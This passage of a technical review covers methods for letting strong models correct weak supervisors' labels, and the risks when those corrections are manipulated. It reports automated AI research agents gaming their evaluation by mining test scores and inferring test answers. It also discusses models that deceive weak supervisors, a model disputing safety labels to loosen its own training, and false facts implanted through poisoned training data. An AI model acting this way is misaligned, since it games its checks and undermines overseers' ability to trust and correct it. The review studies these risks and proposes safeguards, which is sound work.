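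A student trained this way can also teach the next one. When a chain of models began with the 0.6-billion-parameter model and passed through intermediate sizes, the final Qwen3-14B solved 48.2% of the puzzles, compared with 44.1% when the smallest model taught it directly. But at each step, the researchers trained a new scoring network on puzzles with known answers.

Correct answers on a related dataset are the method's main requirement, and its scores became less reliable when the task changed format, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. A small set of correct labels from the target dataset can show how far to trust the scores. The researchers use it to choose the lowest cut-off for which an upper bound on the share of wrong labels is acceptable:

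upper bound = share wrong in the checked sample + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of checked labels above the cut-off and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. If 2% of the checked labels are wrong and δ is 5%, about 235 checked labels are enough to bound the error rate at 10%. In their test, with a target error rate of 10%, this rule kept 16% of the labels, and the measured error rate stayed below the target. The formula assumes the cut-off is fixed in advance. Trying many cut-offs and keeping the best one weakens the guarantee unless the bound is adjusted.

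### Replacing the labels altogether

Internal coherence maximisation discards the supervisor's labels. Its authors at Anthropic and elsewhere, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a new set of labels that a pretrained model finds mutually predictable, meaning that it can infer each label from all the others. The score for a set of labels is

α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − number of contradictions

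where α is usually between 20 and 50. Suppose four statements have labels that the model can each predict from the other three with probability 0.9. The sum is 4 × ln 0.9, or −0.42. If the labels follow no pattern that the model recognises, it can predict each only with probability 0.5, and the sum is −2.77. The contradiction term rules out some easy solutions, such as labelling everything "true". It uses simple rules, for example that two different answers to the same mathematics problem can't both be right.

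Trying every combination of labels is impossible for thousands of examples, so the method searches step by step:

1. Give eight examples random labels.
2. Pick another example, which may already have a label. Put all the other labelled examples in the model's prompt and take the label that the model finds most probable.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try the consistent combinations and keep the one with the highest score.
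4. Keep the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score, keep it only with a probability that shrinks with the size of the loss and as the search goes on.
5. Repeat, then fine-tune the model on the final labels.

Because the search returns to earlier examples, it can undo bad choices. Starting from eight wrong labels lowered accuracy only moderately.

The table compares a contrast-consistent probe with fine-tuning on three kinds of labels. The model is Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters for the mathematics task and 70 billion for TruthfulQA and Alpaca. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, and Alpaca asks which of two chatbot answers is better.

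| Task | The dataset's labels | Labels from GPT-4o | Internal coherence maximisation | Contrast-consistent probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Checking mathematics solutions (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% | – |

On Alpaca, each label in the dataset comes from one annotator, while the test uses the majority vote of four, so the new labels beat a single annotator. The last task is closest to having a supervisor who knows less than the model. Five annotators were right on 60% of a sample of test pairs, compared with 80% for the model after fine-tuning on its own labels.

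The TruthfulQA result is encouraging for factual labels, because popular misconceptions are also fairly coherent and the search could have settled on them instead of the truth. However, the benchmark dates from 2021, so its answers may be in the model's pretraining data, and the researchers could not check whether they were. On the smaller 8-billion-parameter model, the method fell moderately short of training on correct labels.

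In a control experiment, prompting the model with the search's labels worked much better than prompting it with correct labels that had been randomly corrupted to the same accuracy. The researchers suspect this is because the search's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, the model agrees with the remaining errors, and checking the new labels for its disagreement will not reveal them.

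The method can't find a concept that the model does not already connect with the task. In one test, the researchers preferred poems that mentioned the sun but told the model only to judge which of two poems was better, and the method did no better than guessing. A supervisor's labels carry information about such preferences, which is lost if all the labels are discarded. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains such methods theoretically by treating the pretrained model as a constraint on which sets of labels are plausible. It describes the search as unsupervised but the full training pipeline as semi-supervised.

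At a larger scale, the researchers used the method to label 5,000 pairs of answers with a pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4. They trained a reward model on these labels, then trained an assistant against it. They trained a second assistant using human labels of the quality that Anthropic uses for its products. The two assistants had about the same average score. The one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. The scores came from a production reward model based on Claude Opus 4, so they reflect the judgement of another Claude model.

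### Anthropic's automated researchers

In 2026 Anthropic gave the problem of correcting weak supervision to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 running in parallel (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). Each copy could propose methods, write code and train models in its own sandbox. The agents shared findings on a forum and could submit predictions to a remote server, which returned the performance gap recovered (PGR). The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base.

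The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Half of the test came from the datasets used in training and the rest from two other benchmarks. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, including training only on the teacher's confident labels, and their best PGR was 0.23. The nine agents' best was 0.97 after five days, or 800 hours of combined work. The run cost about $18,000 in computing and model use.

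Each agent started from a different, loosely worded research direction, such as reweighting the data or using the model's internal activations. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few ideas, mostly training the student on its own predictions, and reached a lower PGR. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that this lower PGR was still almost triple the human result. Requiring the agents to follow a fixed sequence of steps also made them less effective.

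**Discounting labels that a probe contradicts.** One of the agents' methods reached a PGR of 0.93. It fits a contrast-consistent probe at each layer of the student, using both orders of every pair of answers, and keeps the layer where the probe's loss is lowest. To settle which side of the probe means "better", the method picks the one that agrees with most of the teacher's labels. It then gives each example a weight:

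- if probe and teacher agree, the higher of their two confidences
- if they disagree, the lower of the two, multiplied by a small number ε

If the probe's confidence is 0.9, the teacher's is 0.7 and ε is 0.1, an example has a weight of 0.9 when they agree and 0.07 when they disagree. Disagreement therefore makes the example about 13 times less likely to be drawn for training. The label doesn't change, so a correct label that the probe wrongly contradicts is mostly lost from training but not reversed.

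After one pass over the resampled data, the method tunes the student without labels. It makes small random changes to some of the student's parameters and moves towards the changes that make its answers more confident and more consistent. Suppose the student gives the first answer a 0.9 chance of being better, and gives the same answer 0.8 when the order is reversed. The consistency is then 0.9. Confidence runs from 0 at a probability of 0.5 to 1 at certainty, so here it is 0.8. Multiplying the two gives a score of 0.72. The method repeats everything with 16 random seeds and averages the predictions after dropping the extremes. The PGR of 0.93 is the result of all these steps together, so we can't tell from it how much the probe's disagreements contributed.

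**Recomputing each label.** The other method estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong on each example and applies Bayes' rule. It reached a PGR of 0.78 in these steps:

1. Ask the untrained student which answer is better, with several wordings and both orders. Its average preference gives a starting probability, and the spread between wordings shows how stable that preference is.
2. Estimate the teacher's error rates as a function of four features: the teacher's confidence, the student's average preference, its stability, and whether teacher and student agree. The method chooses the rates that make the teacher's actual labels most probable, without using any correct labels.
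3. Combine the starting probability with the teacher's label to get a new probability for each example.
4. Train the student on the new probabilities, use its predictions to estimate the teacher's error rates again, and recompute the labels. Do this twice.

Suppose the student gives answer A a 0.8 chance of being better, but the teacher prefers B. On examples like this one, the teacher picks B 30% of the time when A is better and 60% of the time when B is better. The new probability for A is 0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.67, so the label changes to a moderate preference for A. If the teacher instead erred 5% of the time in either direction, the probability for A would be 0.17 and the label would still favor B.

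The calculation is the same as for a single disagreement, but it uses error rates for each example instead of an average. This removes confident learning's assumption that errors depend only on the true class. It still infers the teacher's reliability from the student's predictions, so if both make the same mistake on some examples, the teacher will look reliable on them.

Three other methods reached PGRs between 0.62 and 0.75. The best trains on the half of the examples whose weak labels fit the student's representation well, for instance because similar examples have the same label. This removes scattered mistakes, but a systematic error also gives similar examples the same label, so the filter would tend to keep it. The second starts with the labels the teacher is most confident about and adds the rest later. The third measures how much the loss on each example falls during training and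 softens the labels where it falls least.

### How much of the gain carries over

The score of 0.97 probably overestimates how well the method would work elsewhere, because the agents could submit as many predictions as they liked and used the test scores to guide their choices. One agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one that scored best and used it to train the next generation. Agents also changed the prediction for a single test example and worked out its correct answer from the change in the score. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions prevented this only when the limit was very tight, at around ten over hundreds of hours.

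Some agents also found shortcuts in the data. On mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was often correct, and on code an agent could run the program against tests, so neither task required the teacher's labels or the student's knowledge. Anthropic reports that its researchers detected and disqualified such entries. They also restricted the agents' search to chat preferences and used mathematics and code only to test whether the finished methods worked on other tasks.

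In that test, researchers could adjust a method's settings but not the method itself. The agents' best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline. Another top method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's answers from before training, which were much weaker on code. Selective training has the same weakness, since its P(IK) scores stopped working on mathematics problems.

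Anthropic also tried one method in its production system, using Claude Sonnet 4 and preferences about the helpfulness of chat answers. The best configuration gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. In its summary, Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to Wen and colleagues, the method tested was the one that recomputes labels with Bayes' rule, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the original task.

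The trial failed because the pretrained model's preferences between the two answers were too weak to correct many labels. In the example above, if the student had given A a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.8, the new probability for A would have been 0.33, and the teacher's label would not have changed. Wen and colleagues suspect they asked the question badly, because the model had to choose A or B in a single token without reasoning first. They did not try letting it reason before answering, and the trial did not cover the method that uses a truth probe.

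## Disagreements that are manipulated

The error rates in the previous sections assume that nobody chose which labels the model gets wrong. That assumption fails if a model disputes labels to further its own aims, or if an outsider has planted false claims in its training data. A small bias can also grow without anyone intending it, because a model's corrections may become training labels for the next round. Honest mistakes that the model and the supervisor share can produce the same error rates, so the best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers control what causes the errors.

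### A model with aims of its own

Suppose a safety dataset pairs two chatbot answers and labels the less harmful one as better. A model with a strong tendency to comply with requests may prefer the other answer. If the developers treat its disagreement as a correction, the next round of training restrains it less. This could happen without the model planning it. In a more worrying version, the model identifies the labels that reviewers can't judge and disputes only those. A limited search found no study in which a model disputed labels to weaken its own training, so this version is supported only by argument.

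The closest experiment is in *Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether a strong student makes its mistakes where its weak teacher can't notice them. The models had to choose the more harmless of two chatbot answers. The teacher learned from 4,000 correct labels and then labelled another 4,000 examples for the student. A third set of 4,000 was used for testing. The models ranged from the smallest GPT-2 to an open model with 6.7 billion parameters.

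Yang and colleagues then trained the student on a second goal that conflicted with harmlessness. In one version, the loss rewarded harmful choices whenever the student already leaned towards them. In another, the student also learned from 4,000 examples in which the label favoured the more helpful answer. The conflict made students fail some test examples that they got right without it. The deception score is the share of these new mistakes that fall on examples the strong model knows and the weak model doesn't. A model counts as knowing an example if, after training on correct labels, it gives the correct answer a probability of at least 0.75.

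All the scores were around or above 0.2, and some exceeded 0.5, mostly with the smallest teacher. They rose as the student became stronger or the teacher weaker. The pattern also appeared when students were given only the teacher's preferred answers, without probabilities, and in further tests with Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters.

Yang and colleagues' test for deception, any score above zero, is too strict. If the strong model alone knew 30% of the test examples, mistakes scattered at random would give a score of about 0.3. With the largest GPT-2 as teacher, the score grew faster than the share of such examples, and Yang and colleagues conclude that stronger students are more prone to deceive. A simpler mechanism may explain this. Where the teacher is unsure, its labels are close to 0.5 or often wrong, so they do little to counter a competing goal. The student can lose accuracy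 there without representing anything about its teacher's knowledge.

Yang and colleagues tried two remedies, with inconclusive results. Training only on labels that the teacher got right with high confidence did not lower the scores. They suggest that the student may infer the teacher's limits from the mix of examples it receives, but such a training set contains nothing to counter the second goal on examples the teacher finds hard, which could also explain the result. Having the teacher train an intermediate model, which then trained the student, lowered the scores somewhat. Even without a second goal, students made mistakes on examples that only they should have known, but Yang and colleagues could not separate this from ordinary copying of wrong labels. They ran each experiment only once.

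In a later paper, *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) use a narrower definition. They count an error only if the strong model gives the correct answer a confidence below 0.25 while the weak model's confidence is between 0.25 and 0.75. This excludes mistakes that the weak model makes just as confidently. They compared four combinations of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on two sets of preferences about chatbot answers, without adding a conflicting goal. The share of the strong model's errors that met the definition ranged from 0.2% to 45.7%, and was below 8% in six of the eight settings. The share never exceeded 4% when the strong model had only been through plain fine-tuning.

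The best predictor of the score was how widely the strong model's confidence varied, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Part of this correlation follows from the score's definition, because a model whose confidence stays near 0.5 can't make a confident error. The standard deviation of the confidence was about 0.12 in the lowest-scoring setting, compared with 0.30 in the highest. Osooli and colleagues call their results exploratory. They used only Llama models, and their measure records where errors fall, which is not evidence of intent.

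Wu et al. (2026), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, tested 16 leading models on prompts that did not ask them to lie. They measured bias towards a hidden objective and inconsistency between a model's apparent beliefs and its answers. For most models, both increased with task difficulty, and larger models did not always do better. If the pattern holds for label checks, a model's stated answer is least reliable on the hard questions where reviewers most need help.

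Training on wrong labels may make a model less trustworthy. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on wrong but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five levels from slightly wrong to absurd. When the wrong answers were about mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst. The effect was larger when the original model had disagreed more strongly with the answers. This is a further reason to remove labels that a strong model confidently contradicts. But each training set contained only wrong answers, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when 5% of the labels are wrong.

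The risk that a model disputes ordinary factual labels to serve its own aims is probably small today. Whether Jupiter or Mercury has the shortest day has no bearing on how developers restrain a model. To dispute labels strategically, a model would also have to recognise which ones will shape later training and predict what reviewers can verify, and do both consistently across thousands of separate questions. This argument is weaker when the labels concern the model's own conduct, such as which of two answers is safer, because disagreements then directly affect how the model behaves after the next round of training.

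### False facts in the training data

A model with an implanted false claim would contradict correct labels, or agree with wrong ones, with the same confidence it has about facts it learned properly. Whether an auditor could notice depends on how deeply the claim is embedded in the model. Researchers have studied this by implanting false facts in models, usually to build test cases for safety research.

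Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. They fine-tuned it on 40,000 model-written documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. The facts ranged from plausible news events to an inverse cube law of gravity. One was that cakes are usually baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model mostly used the false facts in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. Telling it that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles only slightly reduced its agreement with the false fact, and longer reasoning made almost no difference.

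Slocum and colleagues trained a truth probe on simple general knowledge and applied it to pairs of statements, one true and one matching a false fact that training had implanted in the model. For most facts, the probe classified the false statement as true and the true one as false. The exceptions tended to be the most absurd claims. A persuasive prompt stating the false fact caused the same reversal without any training, although the model then abandoned the claim when challenged. An auditor who uses a probe therefore has to keep disputed claims out of the prompt.

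Slocum and colleagues got better results with a stricter probe. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and added 20 facts they had not trained it on. They then trained probes to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 facts and tested each probe on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, which were all of the events dated after the model's original training data ended and three of the five earlier events. An auditor would struggle to build such a probe because it learns from examples of implanted facts. Slocum and colleagues also acknowledge that the probes may detect the style of the synthetic documents instead of disbelief.

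Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used a different internal signal. They translated middle-layer activations into the words those activations make more likely, then counted how often words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared. The count rose when Qwen3-8B, an open model, processed a false fact. After the model was trained on documents about one false fact, the count stayed low for that fact but still rose for others. They also trained a single model on thousands of facts to accept any claim placed in a special field in the prompt. It acted on unfamiliar claims in 86% of simple tests, compared with 9% for the original model, and the count stayed near zero for those claims too.

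How the training data presents a false claim also matters. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained models on 12 false versions of news events, using one dataset that only asserted the false outcome and another that described a coherent world in which it was true. Models trained on the bare assertions tended to keep representing the true outcome while stating the false one, and they became more misaligned on 11 of the 12 facts. With the coherent-world data, a truth probe came to favour the false outcome for most facts. Such a probe may therefore catch a claim that a model has only learned to repeat, but miss one that fits a consistent story. A safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any of these datasets, so screening the data for harmful content doesn't help.

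Implants can leave other traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares models' activations before and after narrow training, including training on five false facts. An auditor needs a copy of the earlier model to use this method. Implants may also have side effects on neighbouring questions. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a 3-billion-parameter model also changed its position on control claims that should have stayed the same. An 8-billion-parameter model kept the controls more stable but did not always extend the false fact to related claims. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* cautions that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies instead of crisp, easily checked beliefs, so passing one such test doesn't show that a model is free of implants.

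These experiments show that an implanted claim can reverse both a model's answers and its internal signals, but not that outsiders have done this to a model used for checking labels. The researchers controlled the fine-tuning, and half of the text in the study by Slocum and colleagues concerned a single fact. An outsider would normally control a far smaller share of the training data, though the experiments don't establish how small a share would be enough. An attack would also have to target a subject that the label check covers, and other models could expose it. Absurd claims are the hardest to implant, so the risk is highest for plausible claims about recent or obscure matters, which reviewers also know least about.

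### Corrections that become the next labels

A feedback loop can arise without an attacker. In the earlier vitamin example, confident learning flagged only the true claims that the annotator had labelled correctly. If someone flips those labels, every true claim about vitamins has a wrong label. A model trained on the new labels learns this pattern perfectly and disagrees with none of them, so the drop in disagreements looks like an improvement in label quality.

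How much a bias grows depends on the fraction of labels that come from the model. Suppose that 10% of images show dogs, and that each classifier predicts "dog" one percentage point more often than its training labels did. Each round, people label some of the new training images correctly and the previous classifier labels the rest. If the classifier labels half of them, the share of "dog" labels levels off at 11%. If it labels 90%, the share levels off at 19%, and if it labels all of them, the share rises by one point every round.

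*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) studied a similar process with 5 million synthetic images, measuring bias as the share of images that a classifier calls dogs. The study retrained the classifier from scratch on the growing dataset in every round. The bias grew more when the classifier had labelled a larger share of the data. In some settings the feedback remained stable, because networks that fit their training data closely tend to reproduce the frequencies of the labels instead of always choosing the most common one. Relabelling with a model's most probable answer lacks that protection, because if 60% of similar images have the label "dog", it gives all of them that label.

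This risk is the most likely to arise in practice because a team only has to reuse a model's corrections. There is still little evidence of it in language models' factual labels. Correcting the labels only once and keeping the originals gives a bias little opportunity to grow.

### Selective silence

A manipulated model can do as much damage by agreeing with wrong labels as by disputing right ones. In the earlier dataset of 10,000 labels, 1,000 are wrong, and an honest model contradicts 95% of the wrong labels and 5% of the right ones. Suppose that 100 of the wrong labels call a certain product safe, and that a second model has learned from planted text to agree with all 100. On all other labels, it behaves like the honest model.

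| | Honest model | Model silent about the product |
|---|---|---|
| Labels contradicted | 1,400 | 1,305 |
| Contradicted labels that were wrong | 950 | 855 |
| Precision | 68% | 66% |
| Wrong labels left after a perfect expert review | 50 | 145 |
| Wrong labels left about the product | 5 | 100 |

Someone who checks only the disagreements sees a precision of 66% instead of 68%, a drop too small to raise suspicion, and never sees the 100 labels about the product.

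Checking a random sample of the 8,695 labels that the model accepted would help. A sample of 300 contains about five wrong labels on average, three of them about the product, and has a 97% chance of containing at least one wrong label about the product. But if the model withheld disagreement on only ten wrong labels, the chance of finding one falls to about 30%. Finding such narrow cases takes a separate sample from each sensitive subject.

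### Reviewers who see the model's answer

An expert who decides on a disputed label may lean towards the model's answer simply from having seen it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), experts assigned topics to transcripts with and without a language model's suggestions. Their labels matched the model's in 43.9% of cases when they worked alone and in 71.5% when they saw the suggestions. This also raised the model's measured accuracy, because the experts' labels served as the standard. The paper concludes that the suggestions biased the experts. Some of the shift could instead reflect good suggestions that the experts would have missed, and only an independent answer key can distinguish this from bias.

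*Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) found less cause for concern. Students who received label suggestions agreed with one another more and were more accurate than students without them. Acceptance rates in two groups stayed at 72–73% and 68–69% as the work went on, and the students corrected many wrong suggestions, so they didn't come to trust the model blindly. But these were ordinary model errors, so the stable acceptance rates can't show how reviewers would handle errors concentrated on one subject they know little about.

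Even mild anchoring matters. Among the honest model's 1,400 disagreements, 450 are model errors. A reviewer who accepts 30% of those errors makes 135 correct labels wrong. These new errors match the model's own mistakes, so the model will not disagree with them in the next round.

A persuasive argument could have a stronger effect than a bare answer. A paper at the 2025 ICLR machine learning conference argued that training on human ratings can unintentionally teach models to mislead their raters. However, *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* (2025), which reviews that paper's code and experiments, suggests that a significant portion of the findings may have another explanation.

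Teams can measure anchoring in their own reviewers with the design used in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025). It had five annotators for each of 200 quotes, a control group that saw no suggestions, and three ways of presenting the model's suggestions to the others. In a label audit, the control group should also not see the given label, because it can anchor reviewers just as the model's answer can.

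### What each safeguard catches

No single check covers all these problems. In a limited search, we found no experiment that tested the safeguards below against a deliberately manipulated label checker, so the table is based on the reasoning and evidence above.

| Safeguard | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Blind adjudication, in which reviewers see neither the label nor the model's answer | Correct labels that the model disputes, and persuasion | Wrong labels that the model accepts, and questions beyond the reviewers' knowledge |
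| Random checks of labels that the model accepts | Broad silence, and errors that the model shares with the supervisor | Silence about a handful of labels |
| Models of different origin | A false claim implanted in one model | Misconceptions that all the models learned from the same public text |
| Planted right and wrong labels | Silence or false disputes on the subjects covered, and careless reviewers | Subjects without planted labels |
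| A cap on relabelling | Runaway feedback, and large numbers of false corrections | Errors already in the labels |
| A small trusted test set | Relabelling that makes the trained model worse overall | Damage confined to a narrow subject |

**Models of different origin.** The results of Sutradhar and Roger support comparing models of different origin, since a model trained to accept one false claim still registered others as false. Origin matters more than the number of models, because two models from the same developer may share training data and therefore the same implanted claim. If the models disagree about a label, that is a good reason to send it to an expert, even if one of them accepts it.

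A few planted errors are enough to expose a model that reports no errors on a subject. An honest model that misses 5% of errors would miss five out of five planted errors about three times in ten million. A model that misses half the planted errors is harder to identify, because a low detection rate may only mean that the subject is difficult. Planted correct labels test whether a model disputes good labels too often. All planted labels should look like the rest of the dataset, because a model may otherwise treat them differently. They also show whether human reviewers accept whatever the model proposes.

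In the dog example, letting the classifier change at most 10% of each round's labels would hold the eventual bias to about 0.1 percentage points. Those changes could still all fall on one subject, so a team also needs a limit for each subject.

**A trusted test set.** Experts have to label this set without the model's help and keep it out of every round of correction, or its labels will drift along with the training labels. Suppose it has 500 questions, five of them about the product in the earlier example. Getting all five wrong instead of right lowers a model's accuracy by one percentage point, which is less than the standard error of 1.3 points for a model with about 90% accuracy. The test set can therefore reveal a general decline, but it can detect a targeted error only if it has enough questions on that subject and someone reports results by subject.
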